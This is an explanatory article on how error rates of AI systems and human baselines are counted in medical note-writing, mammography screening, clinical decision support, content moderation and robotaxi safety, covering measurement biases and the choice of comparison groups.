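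The physicians found that 18% of the drafts left out something they would have included, 11.5% contained invented information, and 9.3% included something from the conversation that was inaccurate or attributed to the wrong person. In 19 drafts, or 5.3%, the physician thought an error could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it. One draft included advice to start taking aspirin for ankle pain, which the doctor hadn't proposed, and another wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes.

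Taylor and colleagues report no matching audit of notes that the physicians wrote themselves, so these percentages can't show whether the scribe made notes more or less accurate. Using the same questionnaire on both kinds of note wouldn't have solved the problem, because it asked whether the draft omitted anything the physician would have included without the AI. A note the physician wrote without the AI includes all of that almost by definition. If the physician forgot to write down a symptom, an independent reviewer with a recording might notice, but the physician probably wouldn't.

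The audit also counted errors in the scribe's drafts before physicians had corrected them, and notes that doctors type themselves have no such draft to audit. Comparing signed notes would be fairer, because those are what other clinicians read. Some of the scribe's errors probably remained in the signed notes, since physicians made no changes to 15% of the 960 drafts that had editing data, but the audit doesn't show how many errors remained.

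Comparable audits of human notes exist. In one, by Palm and colleagues, blinded reviewers found invented content in 20% of the physicians' notes. Comparing the California scribe's 11.5% with that figure would be misleading. The scribe's rate would look like little more than half the human rate, although the AI notes that Palm and colleagues tested did worse than the physicians'. The California scribe may have been better, but its auditors were busy doctors checking drafts from memory, and they may have missed errors that a reviewer with a recording would have caught.

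The mismatch can therefore favour either side. If a hospital audits only the AI notes, it will find errors only in those notes, and the software may look worse than it is. If the hospital then compares its results with those of a stricter audit of human notes from elsewhere, the software may look better than it is.

### Counting the cancers that screening missed

MASAI, a large Swedish trial of breast screening, avoided these problems by choosing at random which women's scans would get AI support and counting the same outcome in both groups. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports the final results.

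The researchers randomised 105,934 women and analysed all but 19 of them. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, which is standard practice in Sweden. In the other group, software marked suspicious areas for the radiologists and gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two of them would read it.

The main outcome was the number of interval cancers. These are breast cancers that screening didn't detect and doctors diagnosed before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. There were 82 in the AI-supported group and 93 in the control group, or 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

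A more thorough screening method will find more cancers, even if some of them grow so slowly that they would never have troubled the patient. Counting the cancers found at screening therefore favors the more thorough method. AI support found 29% more cancers, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. This resembles the surveillance bias in hospitals that scanned more patients for blood clots, except that here the extra findings make the more thorough method look better instead of worse.

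Interval cancers are a fairer outcome because the screening software plays no part in finding them. They are typically diagnosed after symptoms appear, and women in both groups had access to the same health service. Some women may have been slow to see a doctor, but random assignment should have divided them about equally between the groups. Interval cancers also matter more to patients because they tend to be aggressive.

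Some interval cancers grow so fast that they weren't visible on the mammogram, so neither radiologists nor software could have caught them. Both groups should have had about the same number of these cancers, and counting them moves the ratio towards 1. The effect on detectable cancers may therefore be larger than the ratio of 0.88 indicates.

The trial's other main result shows why the choice of outcome matters. Sensitivity, the share of screen-detected and interval cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without it, a statistically significant difference. The published figures imply that screening found about 76 more cancers with AI support (338 versus 262), but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers.

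Most of the improvement in sensitivity therefore came from the extra cancers found at screening. If the AI-supported group had had 93 interval cancers, as the control group did, its sensitivity would still have been about 78%. Some of the extra cancers would probably have become dangerous more than two years later, and finding those early would be a real benefit. Others might never have caused harm. The trial's two-year follow-up can't distinguish between these two kinds of cancer.

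The difference in interval cancers could easily be due to chance. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports 0.21 fewer per 1,000 women with AI support, with a confidence interval from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more. But the trial aimed to check that AI support wasn't appreciably worse. The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more interval cancers, and the upper end of their confidence interval was 18% more. AI support also cut the radiologists' reading work by 44% without increasing the rate of false alarms.

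These results are good evidence for using the software as the trial did. They don't show that AI reads mammograms better than radiologists do, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram in both groups. As with Tesla's supervised driving, the results came from a person and a system working together. If the software had read the low-risk scans alone, the number of interval cancers might have been different.

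### Better notes in Kenya

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) tested a tool called AI Consult at 15 Penda Health clinics in Nairobi. The study searched for errors in the same way among clinicians with and without the tool, but it measured them through the clinicians' notes, which the tool had changed in the group that used it. OpenAI, whose GPT-4o model powers the tool, funded the study and helped to analyse it.

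Most of the clinicians were clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. Penda randomly gave half of the clinicians at each clinic access to the tool. It checks the notes as the clinician types and shows a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal appears as a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge, but they can ignore the advice.

A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 of the study's nearly 40,000 visits, without knowing which clinicians had used AI or what the study was about. In the main period, they found 32% fewer errors in history-taking with the AI tool, 10% fewer in ordering tests, 16% fewer in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment. The published figures imply that treatment errors fell from about 57% of visits to 49%.

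Penda's staff filed only 12 voluntary safety reports during the study, seven about patients in the AI group and five about the others. Per visit, the AI group had 29% more reports, although the physicians had found fewer errors in its notes. Twelve reports are far too few to show a real difference, but someone who had only those reports might have concluded that the tool was slightly harmful. The physicians' ratings suggest that there was roughly one safety report for every 1,700 visits with a treatment error.

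Using the same raters for both groups removed much of the mismatch, but the raters could judge only what the clinicians had written down. By the end of the study, the typical note was about 600 characters long in the AI group and 490 in the other. A clinician who asked about a patient's allergies but didn't record the answer would look careless. The longer notes may help explain why the largest improvement was in history-taking, where the ratings depend most on how much the clinician writes. The fall in treatment errors is harder to explain by note length, because it included fewer inappropriate prescriptions and clinicians in both groups had to record what they prescribed.

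When two physicians rated the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained an error was only modestly better than chance. If they flagged some errors at random in both groups, the tool's real effect would be larger than the measured effect.

Korom and colleagues also had language models rate the notes. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 found 21.5% fewer treatment errors in the AI group, while physicians found 13% fewer. GPT-4.1 agreed with individual physicians slightly more often than they agreed with each other, which supports its ratings. But clinicians in the AI group had revised their notes in response to feedback from another OpenAI model, so a similar model may have rated those notes too favourably, as Korom and colleagues acknowledge.

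The tool also ran silently for clinicians without access, recording the warnings it would have shown them, so detection was the same in both groups. By the end, about 20% of visits in the AI group finished with an unresolved red warning, against 40% in the other group. But Penda had coached the AI group to reduce this number and had shown its clinicians how they ranked against their peers. The result shows that clinicians in the AI group acted on the warnings, but not that their patients were better off.

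Patients' own accounts didn't settle that. Eight days after their visits, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. About 60% of patients had no follow-up answer. Whether patients later sought care elsewhere was also a poor guide to quality, since those who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to do so, perhaps because they were pleased to leave with a prescription.

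### Following the patients instead of the notes

A later trial at Penda measured patient outcomes more carefully. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers between April and July 2025, and published the results in June 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. Random assignment again determined whether the officers worked with or without AI Consult. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical help but had no role in the research.

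The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, and suffering harm such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants who didn't know which group each patient was in phoned everyone on days 3 and 14, and kept trying those they couldn't reach. They lost touch with about 1% of patients. Two Kenyan family physicians then judged each possible failure without knowing whether the clinician had used AI.

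Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). After adjusting for differences between clinicians and clinics, the researchers estimated an odds ratio of 0.77 in favour of AI, with a confidence interval of 0.55 to 1.08. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reported this as a 23% decrease in treatment failures that wasn't statistically significant. The decrease comes from the adjustment, since recorded failures were slightly more common with AI.

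Adjustment made sense because the trial's statistician had randomised clinicians rather than patients, and some clinics ended up with very uneven groups. One clinic contributed 585 patients to the control group and 90 to the AI group, while another contributed 24 and 329. If patients at some clinics were sicker or easier to follow up, the unadjusted comparison would partly reflect where patients were treated. The adjusted figure was the trial's main analysis, but its interval still includes the possibility of no benefit or even slight harm.

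The notes improved again, and judged on them alone, the trial would have looked like a clear success. Physicians reviewed 2,000 visits and found that the odds of an appropriate diagnosis and of an appropriate treatment plan were each about 70% higher with AI. They also judged 92% of a sample of the tool's red warnings to be mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% to be unsafe or inappropriate to some degree.

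Better decisions may have helped patients too little, or too slowly, for a two-week follow-up to detect. Many people with minor infections recover whatever their clinician does. The researchers planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. That was optimistic for a tool that clinicians could ignore. In a review of 1,000 visits with red warnings, clinicians fully followed the advice in only about a fifth. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

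## Are the mistakes of AI moderators and human moderators counted in the same way?

The mistakes of AI and human moderators are usually counted differently. Platforms publish error rates for software alone or for software and people combined, and appeals cover only the few decisions that someone disputes. Some researchers have scored AI models and human moderators against the same labels, but their results depend on which posts they chose and who wrote the labels.

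### Twice the catch and 60% fewer mistakes

In March 2026 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced that it would shift more of its moderation to AI. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) reports that AI systems for detecting adult sexual solicitation caught over twice as much rule-breaking content as people did and cut the rate of mistakes by over 60%.

To check this, a reader would need to know which posts were in the test, who decided which of them broke the rules, what counted as a mistake, and whether the software and the people reviewed equally difficult cases. Meta discloses none of this. It says the results come from early-stage testing, and explains in general terms that before using an AI system, it compares the system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers.

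It doesn't identify the "people" in the comparison either. They may have been contractors, since Meta has long paid outside companies such as Accenture to review posts, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). If Meta's most experienced reviewers decided which answers were correct and contractors provided the human baseline, the test would show that the software agrees with Meta's experts more often than contractors do.

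The definition of "mistake" matters just as much. Suppose that 200 posts in a test break the rules. Human moderators remove 80 of them, along with 20 harmless posts. The AI system catches 160 of the 200, twice as many as the humans.

- If the rate of mistakes is the share of removals that are wrong, the people's rate is 20%. A 60% cut brings it down to 8%, or about 14 of the AI system's 174 removals. The number of harmless posts removed has then fallen by only 30%, from 20 to 14.
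- If missed posts also count as mistakes, the people made 140, because they missed 120 posts and wrongly removed 20. An AI system that missed 40 and wrongly removed the same 20 would make 60 mistakes, or 57% fewer, without sparing a single harmless post.

Meta adds that the change protects more people from wrongful enforcement, so it probably meant wrong removals, but it doesn't give the denominator.

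The software may also have caught twice as much because it looked at more posts. If it scanned everything while people saw only what users had reported, it would find more, just as hospitals find more blood clots when they do more scans. Meta's announcement includes another figure with this problem, 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. The human count is zero by definition, and the figure leaves out any scams that people caught and the software missed.

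Later figures were more modest. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that in Meta's internal tests language models made 13% fewer errors on average than humans and found 10% more violations. Sexual solicitation may therefore have been one of the areas where the software performed best. By then, language models had replaced half of all human review requests. Some employees complained that Meta had too few measures of the models' performance, which Meta disputes.

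### Less than 0.1% of what?

Moderation teams rely on three main measures. Precision is the share of removals that were correct, so the people in the example had a precision of 80 out of 100, or 80%. Recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that moderators caught, which in the example was 80 out of 200, or 40%. Prevalence is the share of content, or of content views, that breaks the rules. If the 200 rule-breaking posts were among 100,000 posts in total, the prevalence was 0.2%.

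A moderator can get high precision by removing only the most blatant posts, or high recall by removing anything suspicious, so neither measure is enough alone. Prevalence measures how much violating content users still see, but it also depends on what people post.

Meta published its first precision figures in December 2025. According to *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), precision was more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, so roughly one removal in ten was wrong. The same page reports that Meta wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content people produced.

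A platform can wrongly remove a small share of all posts even if a large share of its removals are wrong, because the two rates have different denominators. Suppose users publish 200 billion posts and a platform wrongly removes 0.05% of them, which is 100 million. If it removed 500 million posts in total, 20% of its removals were wrong. If it removed 2 billion, only 5% were. The 0.05% is the same in both cases, so you can't tell from it how careful the platform was.

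Most of those 200 billion posts are ones no moderator would consider removing, such as birthday greetings. If users posted twice as many greetings, the error rate would halve without any decision getting better. Comparing this rate with a human moderator's would also create an exposure mismatch. A moderator who reviews 1,000 reported posts and wrongly removes 20 has an error rate of 2%, which looks much worse than 0.1%, but the reported posts don't include the greetings that lower the other rate.

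A rate this small can also hide a serious failure. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) repeats the 0.1% figure and mentions that a bug briefly more than doubled wrong removals. If the usual rate were 0.04%, Meta could have made twice as many wrong removals for a whole quarter and still reported less than 0.1%.

Precision, the more informative figure, has since improved, at least on Instagram. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts it at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026.

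These figures still don't provide a human baseline. According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), people label a sample of the content Meta has acted on. Sometimes two people label the same item and a third settles disagreements. The sample includes decisions by software and by human reviewers, and Meta publishes one combined figure. If software made 90% of the removals, an overall precision of 91% could mean 93% for software and 73% for people, or 90% for software and 100% for people.

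Spam also makes the average harder to interpret. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) notes that Facebook acts on hundreds of millions of pieces of spam each quarter, but on fewer than 10 million pieces of content for violence and incitement. If Facebook removed 300 million pieces of spam with 95% precision and 8 million violent posts with 50% precision, the combined precision would be 94%. A separate figure for human moderators would help only if Meta also broke it down by type of content, because Meta leaves the most complex decisions to human moderators.

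### When the labellers change

Measured prevalence can change because reviewers label content differently. Meta estimates prevalence by labelling samples of content for violations. In the last quarter of 2025, its estimate for nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.09–0.11%. Meta said prevalence "appeared to increase" because it had improved reviewer training and workflows, which affected how reviewers labelled the samples.

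Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) attributes a reported rise in violent content on Facebook to better training of labellers. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) describes an apparent rise in nudity on Instagram but says that views of it had not increased.

Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how Pinterest measures prevalence and explain why small labelling errors matter so much:

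measured prevalence = r × true prevalence + f × (1 − true prevalence)

Here r is the share of rule-breaking views that the labeller recognises, and f is the share of harmless views that the labeller wrongly flags. Suppose true prevalence is 0.1%, r is 90% and f is 0.1%. The labeller correctly flags 0.09% of all views and wrongly flags almost 0.1%, so measured prevalence is 0.19%, nearly twice the true figure.

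The published percentages therefore fit two explanations of Instagram's increase. Labellers may have wrongly flagged three or four more harmless views in every 10,000, or they may have recognised, say, 92% of real violations instead of 60%. The second explanation is closer to what Meta means by better training.

In March 2026 Meta said it had begun using AI to help measure prevalence, and that its next reports would reflect this. The next report showed nudity on Facebook falling from 0.10–0.11% of views to 0.07–0.08%, and Meta credited language models it had deployed to close enforcement gaps. Meta doesn't say in its summary whether people or AI labelled the samples. The fall is about as large as the rise on Instagram that came from labelling changes, so readers need to know whether the labellers changed this time too.

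### When similar models enforce and measure

Using AI both to enforce the rules and to measure the results creates a further risk, because a model may miss the same violations both times. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 views would be of nudity if the platform did nothing. An enforcement model blocks 70 of them but misses 30 because the images are in an unfamiliar style. If the same model then labels a sample of the remaining views, it will miss those images again, and measured prevalence will be zero when the true figure is about 0.03%. If it also checks a sample of its own removals, it will label them all as correct, and its measured precision will be 100%.

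Two different models would share fewer blind spots, but might still share some if their developers trained them on similar data. The bias would also distort a comparison with human moderators, because people make different mistakes from the model, and the model would detect more of theirs than of its own. Epidemiologists call this differential misclassification.

Pinterest separates enforcement from measurement. Dobi and colleagues use the enforcement models' scores only to decide which posts to sample more heavily, then reweight the results to correct for the uneven sampling. A separate language model labels the posts. Before Pinterest publishes a new measure internally, staff compare the model's results with the majority vote of three human reviewers, and people continue to check a random subsample afterwards.

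Those checks also allow a correction. Rearranging the formula gives:

true prevalence = (measured prevalence − f) ÷ (r − f)

In the example, this turns 0.19% back into 0.1%. But people have to check many harmless posts to estimate f. If f is 0.1%, reviewing 1,000 of them will turn up about one false alarm, which is too few for a reliable estimate.

### Why appeals are a poor error rate

Successful appeals are an unreliable measure of mistakes because few people appeal, and those with a good case are probably more likely to. Suppose a platform removes a million posts and 10% of the removals are wrong. If users appeal 2% of the wrong removals and 0.2% of the correct ones, there will be 2,000 valid appeals and 1,800 invalid ones. An appeals body that made no errors would side with the user in 53% of appeals, although only 10% of removals were wrong. Dividing successful appeals by all removals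 would give an error rate of 0.2%, which is far too low.

Appeals can still help detect a change. DSA Observatory reports that Meta's actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled in late 2024, to 66.6 million in a quarter. The number of appeals stayed level, but the number that succeeded more than doubled, which suggests that Meta was removing more harmless posts, though it doesn't show how many.

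Missed content is even less likely to lead to an appeal. Users whose posts are removed know about it and have a reason to object. When a platform leaves up a scam, an appeal happens only if somebody recognises the scam, reports it and then disputes the platform's refusal to act.

Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that settles disputes between users and platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act, shows how much these figures depend on who complains. It made about 10,300 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). In 7,378 of them, mostly about suspended accounts, it decided for the user by default, without reviewing the content, because the platform hadn't supplied it. Those decisions don't show whether the platform was right.

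| Kind of dispute | Decisions after review | Share that went against the platform |
|---|---|---|
| Platform removed content | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Platform left content up | Over 2,100 | 63% |
| Platform suspended an account | Fewer than 150 | 35% |
| All reviewed disputes | 2,907 | 59% |

Counting the defaults as platform errors would raise the overall share from 59% to 88%. Early coverage counted defaults and errors together. Tech Policy Press (2025) reported that the Centre had overturned over three-quarters of the first 1,500 decisions, either because they were wrong or because the platform hadn't provided the content.

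Even the 59% isn't an error rate for moderation, because a group that picks clear violations to dispute will win nearly every time, however well the platform moderates everything else. The Centre received nearly 5,000 eligible disputes about content that platforms had left up, against about 2,000 about removals. Campaign groups submitted many of these cases in bulk, so the totals don't show that missed violations outnumber wrongful removals. Three groups that focus on hate speech accounted for more than 1,000 of the reviewed cases. The Centre agreed with one of them, the Slovak group digiQ, 84% of the time, and with the Polish group NEVER AGAIN 64% of the time. Another organisation disputed hundreds of racist comments about a single football match, and the Centre agreed with it in all 20 cases reviewed so far.

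The platforms also dispute some of the Centre's judgments, which aren't binding. They had carried out only a handful of the judgments in the three groups' cases, and had rejected or ignored the rest. The Centre doesn't separate moderation decisions made by software from those made by people, so its figures couldn't show which makes more mistakes even if users appealed at random.

### A duty that covers only software

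The Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish accuracy figures only for automated moderation. A regulator may therefore learn that a platform's software is wrong in 5% of its decisions without learning whether its staff are wrong in 2% or 10%. The Californian audit of AI-written medical notes also lacked a matching human figure.

DSA Observatory considers the accuracy figures that platforms have published so far essentially meaningless. For instance, if a platform counted an automated decision as wrong only when staff reversed it, the staff would be right by definition, and unreviewed errors would count as correct decisions.

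The gap was foreseeable. In 2019, independent experts commissioned by Facebook asked the company to publish precision and recall for both human and automated decisions. Facebook replied that ambiguous cases would complicate such measures, although it already used them internally. When the European Commission consulted on the new law in 2020, its questionnaire listed the kinds of figures companies were already publishing voluntarily, and the final requirements closely resemble that list. DSA Observatory suggests that regulators could still get better figures through the largest platforms' annual risk reports, and that approved researchers could request internal data.

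### Models and moderators scored against the same labels

A fairer method is to give software and people the same posts and have experts decide on the right answers. Pinterest does this with a set of expert-labelled posts. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) describes this set as the benchmark for both the company's human reviewers and its language models. Dobi and colleagues report results for two policy areas. The table shows how many percentage points each labeller scored above or below a single trained, non-expert reviewer.

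| Labeller | Precision, area A | Recall, area A | Precision, area B | Recall, area B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three people | +3.4 | +3.3 | +2.6 | +2.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | +1.7 | −8.0 | −0.2 | −7.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −4.3 | +4.0 | −3.6 | +8.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +1.7 | −14.0 | −3.9 | −4.1 |
| Majority of three AI labels | +3.7 | −5.0 | −0.8 | −0.4 |

In area A, a larger share of GPT-5.4's flags were correct than of a single human reviewer's, but GPT-5.4 also missed more violations. Pinterest could truthfully report either result. The comparison also depends on the human baseline, since GPT-5.4's precision was 1.7 points above that of one reviewer and 1.7 points below that of three reviewers voting together. The pattern in area A comes partly from the instructions, which Pinterest had tuned to reduce false alarms.

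People did much better in a test by the brand-safety company Zefr, which helps advertisers avoid unsuitable videos. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) used 1,500 videos and combined precision and recall into an F1 score, which is low if either is low. Human reviewers scored 0.98 and the best model scored 0.91, though the models tested are now old.

But the reviewers had written the labels themselves. A senior colleague checked a sample, and the human score reflects how often that colleague agreed with them. When a video was open to interpretation and the colleague accepted the reviewer's reading, the reviewer was scored as correct and any model that read it differently as incorrect. The check did catch some human errors, such as a reviewer clearing a video about a fictional serial killer that every model had correctly flagged.

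For some rules, it is doubtful that there is a right answer. Chou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?*, studied posts on the social network Bluesky, whose moderators label posts as rude if they are disrespectful "without constructive purpose". Two of the researchers independently labelled 520 posts that Bluesky had marked as rude and 786 random posts without a label. The researchers agreed with each other and with Bluesky's moderators on 83% to 92% of posts, and seven language models agreed with the moderators on 84% to 91%. If Bluesky's decisions were the reference standard, a model with a 16% error rate could match them about as well as another person would.

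The choice of posts can determine the result before anyone has judged them. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) compared several models with Bluesky's moderation service on three samples of 1,000 posts that might contain violations. Two of the researchers labelled every post, and a third settled their disagreements. The results for Google's Gemini 3.5 were as follows.

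| Sample | Posts that broke the rules | Bluesky's precision | Bluesky's recall | Gemini's precision | Gemini's recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random posts | 2.7% | 100% | 12% | 55% | 67% |
| Posts that Bluesky had labelled | 83.7% | 83% | 100% | 88% | 97% |
| Similar posts that it had not labelled | 34.6% | None flagged | 0% | 80% | 87% |

Bluesky's recall had to be 100% in the second sample, which contained only posts it had labelled, and zero in the third, which contained only posts it hadn't. Neither figure measures the quality of its moderation.

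The random sample is the fairest of the three, but it contains only about 27 violations. Bluesky caught about three of them and flagged no harmless posts. Gemini caught about 18 and flagged about 15 harmless posts. Majumdar and colleagues conclude that the models substantially outperform Bluesky's system, since Gemini's F1 score was 0.60 and Bluesky's was 0.22. However, F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, and a platform might not. At the same rate, Gemini would have wrongly flagged about 17 million of the 1.14 billion posts the researchers collected from ten months of Bluesky's traffic.

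Bluesky's results also combine decisions by software and people, so they aren't a purely human baseline. Software applies the labels for pornography, nudity, graphic images and self-harm, while people apply those for rudeness, intolerance and threats. Gemini was shown every post in the sample, but Bluesky's moderators may never have seen most of the posts they missed. To find out whether the moderators judge posts better or worse than Gemini does, researchers would have to show them the same 1,000 random posts.

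## Which humans, in which conditions, should the baseline describe?

The baseline should describe whoever would have done the task if the AI system had not, with the equipment and in the conditions they would have had. Researchers can't observe this counterfactual baseline directly, so they estimate it from people doing similar work. Choosing the wrong people can invalidate a comparison even when both sides count the same outcome.

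Deaths are the easiest crash outcome to match, but the human rate still depends on where people drive. In the 2022 benchmarks that Scanlon and colleagues calculated, 18 cars and light trucks were in a fatal crash for every billion miles driven on US surface streets. In San Francisco the figure was 39.5, based on only 34 vehicles. A robotaxi fleet in the city with a rate of 30 would look 67% more dangerous than the average American driver but 24% safer than the average driver in San Francisco.

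### Counties, roads and vehicles

Scanlon and colleagues built separate baselines for the counties containing Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles, using police records and official mileage estimates. They included only passenger vehicles on surface streets, to match commercial robotaxis, which were passenger vehicles that did not yet use freeways.

Location affected the human crash rate most. After correction for unreported crashes, the injury crash rate in San Francisco was 3.3 times the national rate. Leaving out freeways raised the police-reported rate by 19% nationally and 33% in San Francisco, while leaving out heavy vehicles and motorcycles raised it by only about 4%.

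An analyst who excludes freeway crashes must also exclude freeway miles. In San Francisco, 5,049 passenger vehicles crashed on surface streets over 862 million miles, or 5.86 per million. Dividing 5,049 by the 1,932 million miles that passenger vehicles covered on all the county's roads would give 2.6 per million and make human drivers look more than twice as safe.

The need for matching mileage data also limits how closely a baseline can fit. Police reports often record the weather and whether a driver had been drinking, but mileage tables don't show how far people drove in the rain or while drunk. Scanlon and colleagues adjusted for county, road type and vehicle type because they could find crash and mileage data for all three. Waymo has since started driving on freeways, and *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*, by Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, extends the benchmarks to cover them.

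### Where and when robotaxis drive

A county average is still too coarse for a taxi service, which goes where its passengers want to go. Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, divided the three counties into cells of about 1.27 square kilometres and calculated the human crash rate in each. They then weighted the cells by Waymo's mileage:

adjusted human rate = sum of (Waymo's miles in each cell × human rate in that cell) ÷ Waymo's total miles

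This adjustment estimates how often people would crash if they spread their driving across the map as Waymo did. The table shows how much it changed the human crash rate, based on 21.9 million Waymo miles up to June 2024.

| Outcome | San Francisco | Phoenix | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reported | +38% | +14% | +21% |
| Any reported injury | +38% | +19% | +34% |
| Airbag deployment | +32% | +12% | +24% |
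| Serious injury or death | +47% | +20% | −1% |
| Death | +10% | +16% | −7% |

In San Francisco, the adjustment raised the police-reported crash rate from 5.86 to 8.08 per million miles. Without it, a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers in every cell would have looked 38% more dangerous. The changes for deaths are based on few crashes and could be due to chance.

The adjustment lowered the baseline for Waymo's early driving in San Francisco, which was mostly in the Sunset, a district with relatively few crashes. It made almost no difference for the company's early fleet in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix.

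Chen and colleagues could study time of day only in San Francisco, using mileage data from 2016. Waymo did 40% of its driving there between 6:30 pm and 3 am, when crash rates are higher, compared with 24% for human drivers. Adjusting for this difference raised the human rate by 7% for police-reported crashes and 16% for airbag crashes. This adjustment can't simply be multiplied by the one for location, because some of the late driving may be in the same busy districts. Streets within a cell also differ, and the road-level mileage data leave out many small streets.

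In the insurance institute's data, Waymo's advantage is 35% when compared with the human rate for the whole San Francisco urban area and about 73% when compared with the county rate. Adjusting the county rate for location raises the advantage to 81%.

Waymo's own researchers designed an adjustment that mostly helps Waymo, which is a reason to check how much the result depends on it. If the adjustment had raised the human injury crash rate by 38% everywhere, removing it would shrink Waymo's latest reduction in injury crashes from 82% to 75%, which is still a large advantage.

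### Average, sober and professional drivers

The average for human drivers includes people who are sober, drunk, alert or exhausted. Waymo compares its cars with all of them because it wants to measure its effect on the "status quo".

Sober drivers are a stricter baseline than the average driver. Suppose drunk drivers cover 2% of the miles and have 20% of the serious crashes. Sober drivers then have 80% of the serious crashes over 98% of the miles, so their rate of serious crashes per mile is 18% below the average. An AI system with a rate 10% below the average would be safer than the average driver but would have serious crashes 10% more often than a sober one.

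Waymo says it can't calculate a baseline for unimpaired drivers in its cities because local figures for impaired crashes and impaired miles are hard to produce. Goodall used a different method, which Scanlon and colleagues describe in their paper on building scientific consensus. He used estimates, drawn from in-car recordings, of how much risky behaviour raises the odds of a crash to adjust the overall crash rate to that of a "sober, rested, attentive, and cautious" driver.

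Sober drivers would have to crash less than a fifth as often as the average driver to cancel an 82% reduction in crashes. If a system's advantage is only 15%, using sober drivers as the baseline instead of average drivers could change whether the system appears safer than humans.

Professional drivers are the obvious alternative to a robotaxi, since many passengers would otherwise have taken a taxi or an Uber. Their crash rate isn't necessarily lower than other people's, because they spend more time on crowded streets, and San Francisco's ride-hailing drivers had a very high crash rate in the recorder study. Waymo says no public source gives both crashes and miles for these drivers across a wide range of outcomes.

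The human driver's car also affects the comparison, as it did when Tesla compared its new cars with the much older US fleet. But if a robotaxi replaces a trip in an old car without automatic braking, the old car belongs in the baseline.

### Waymo's simulated attentive driver

Nobody has crash rates for drivers who are always attentive, so Waymo simulates such a driver. Its model, NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on the conflict"), represents a sober person who is already looking at the danger when it appears. No real driver matches the model all the time, since everyone looks away from the road now and then.

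In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues tested the model on fatal crashes in Chandler between 2008 and 2017. An outside engineering firm reconstructed the crashes without knowing who would use the results. The researchers then replaced one of the drivers with Waymo's software.

In 39 simulations, the software replaced the driver who had to respond to someone else's unexpected move. It avoided 20 of these crashes without an emergency manoeuvre, and in 3 another vehicle hit it from behind. In the remaining 16 it had to brake or swerve hard. The researchers reran those 16 with NIEON taking over once the conflict had begun.

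Waymo's software avoided 12 of the 16 crashes and NIEON avoided 10. Compared with the original crashes, the estimated risk of serious injury fell by 93% with the software and 84% with NIEON. The software did better mainly because it reacted sooner. All six of NIEON's crashes involved a vehicle turning left across its path, and in three of them it hadn't started to brake or swerve before the impact.

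A difference of two crashes is small and depends on how quickly the model reacts. The researchers estimated reaction times from recordings of real crashes and near-crashes. For each type of conflict, people defined when the first sign of danger appeared and when the danger became clear. The model used a single reaction time for each situation, although reaction times vary among attentive people. At 40 mph a car travels about 9 metres in half a second, so a slightly different reaction time could turn a crash into a near miss.

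Another assumption makes NIEON better than a real person. The simulation tries braking alone, braking while swerving left, and braking while swerving right, and uses whichever turns out best. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022) point out in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* that a human has to choose a direction without knowing the outcome.

NIEON also starts from the speed and position that Waymo's software chose. The comparison therefore can't show whether a careful person would have slowed down earlier and avoided the emergency. In one case the software was driving at the speed limit, slightly faster than the original driver, and NIEON's simulated crash was more dangerous than the real one.

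In June 2026, Waymo (2026) introduced a newer model, the Reference Driver (ReD), developed with Delft University of Technology. ReD keeps updating its estimate of what other road users will do, chooses its own manoeuvre, and can slow down before a conflict begins. It also doesn't need people to annotate each scenario. These changes address several of NIEON's weaknesses.

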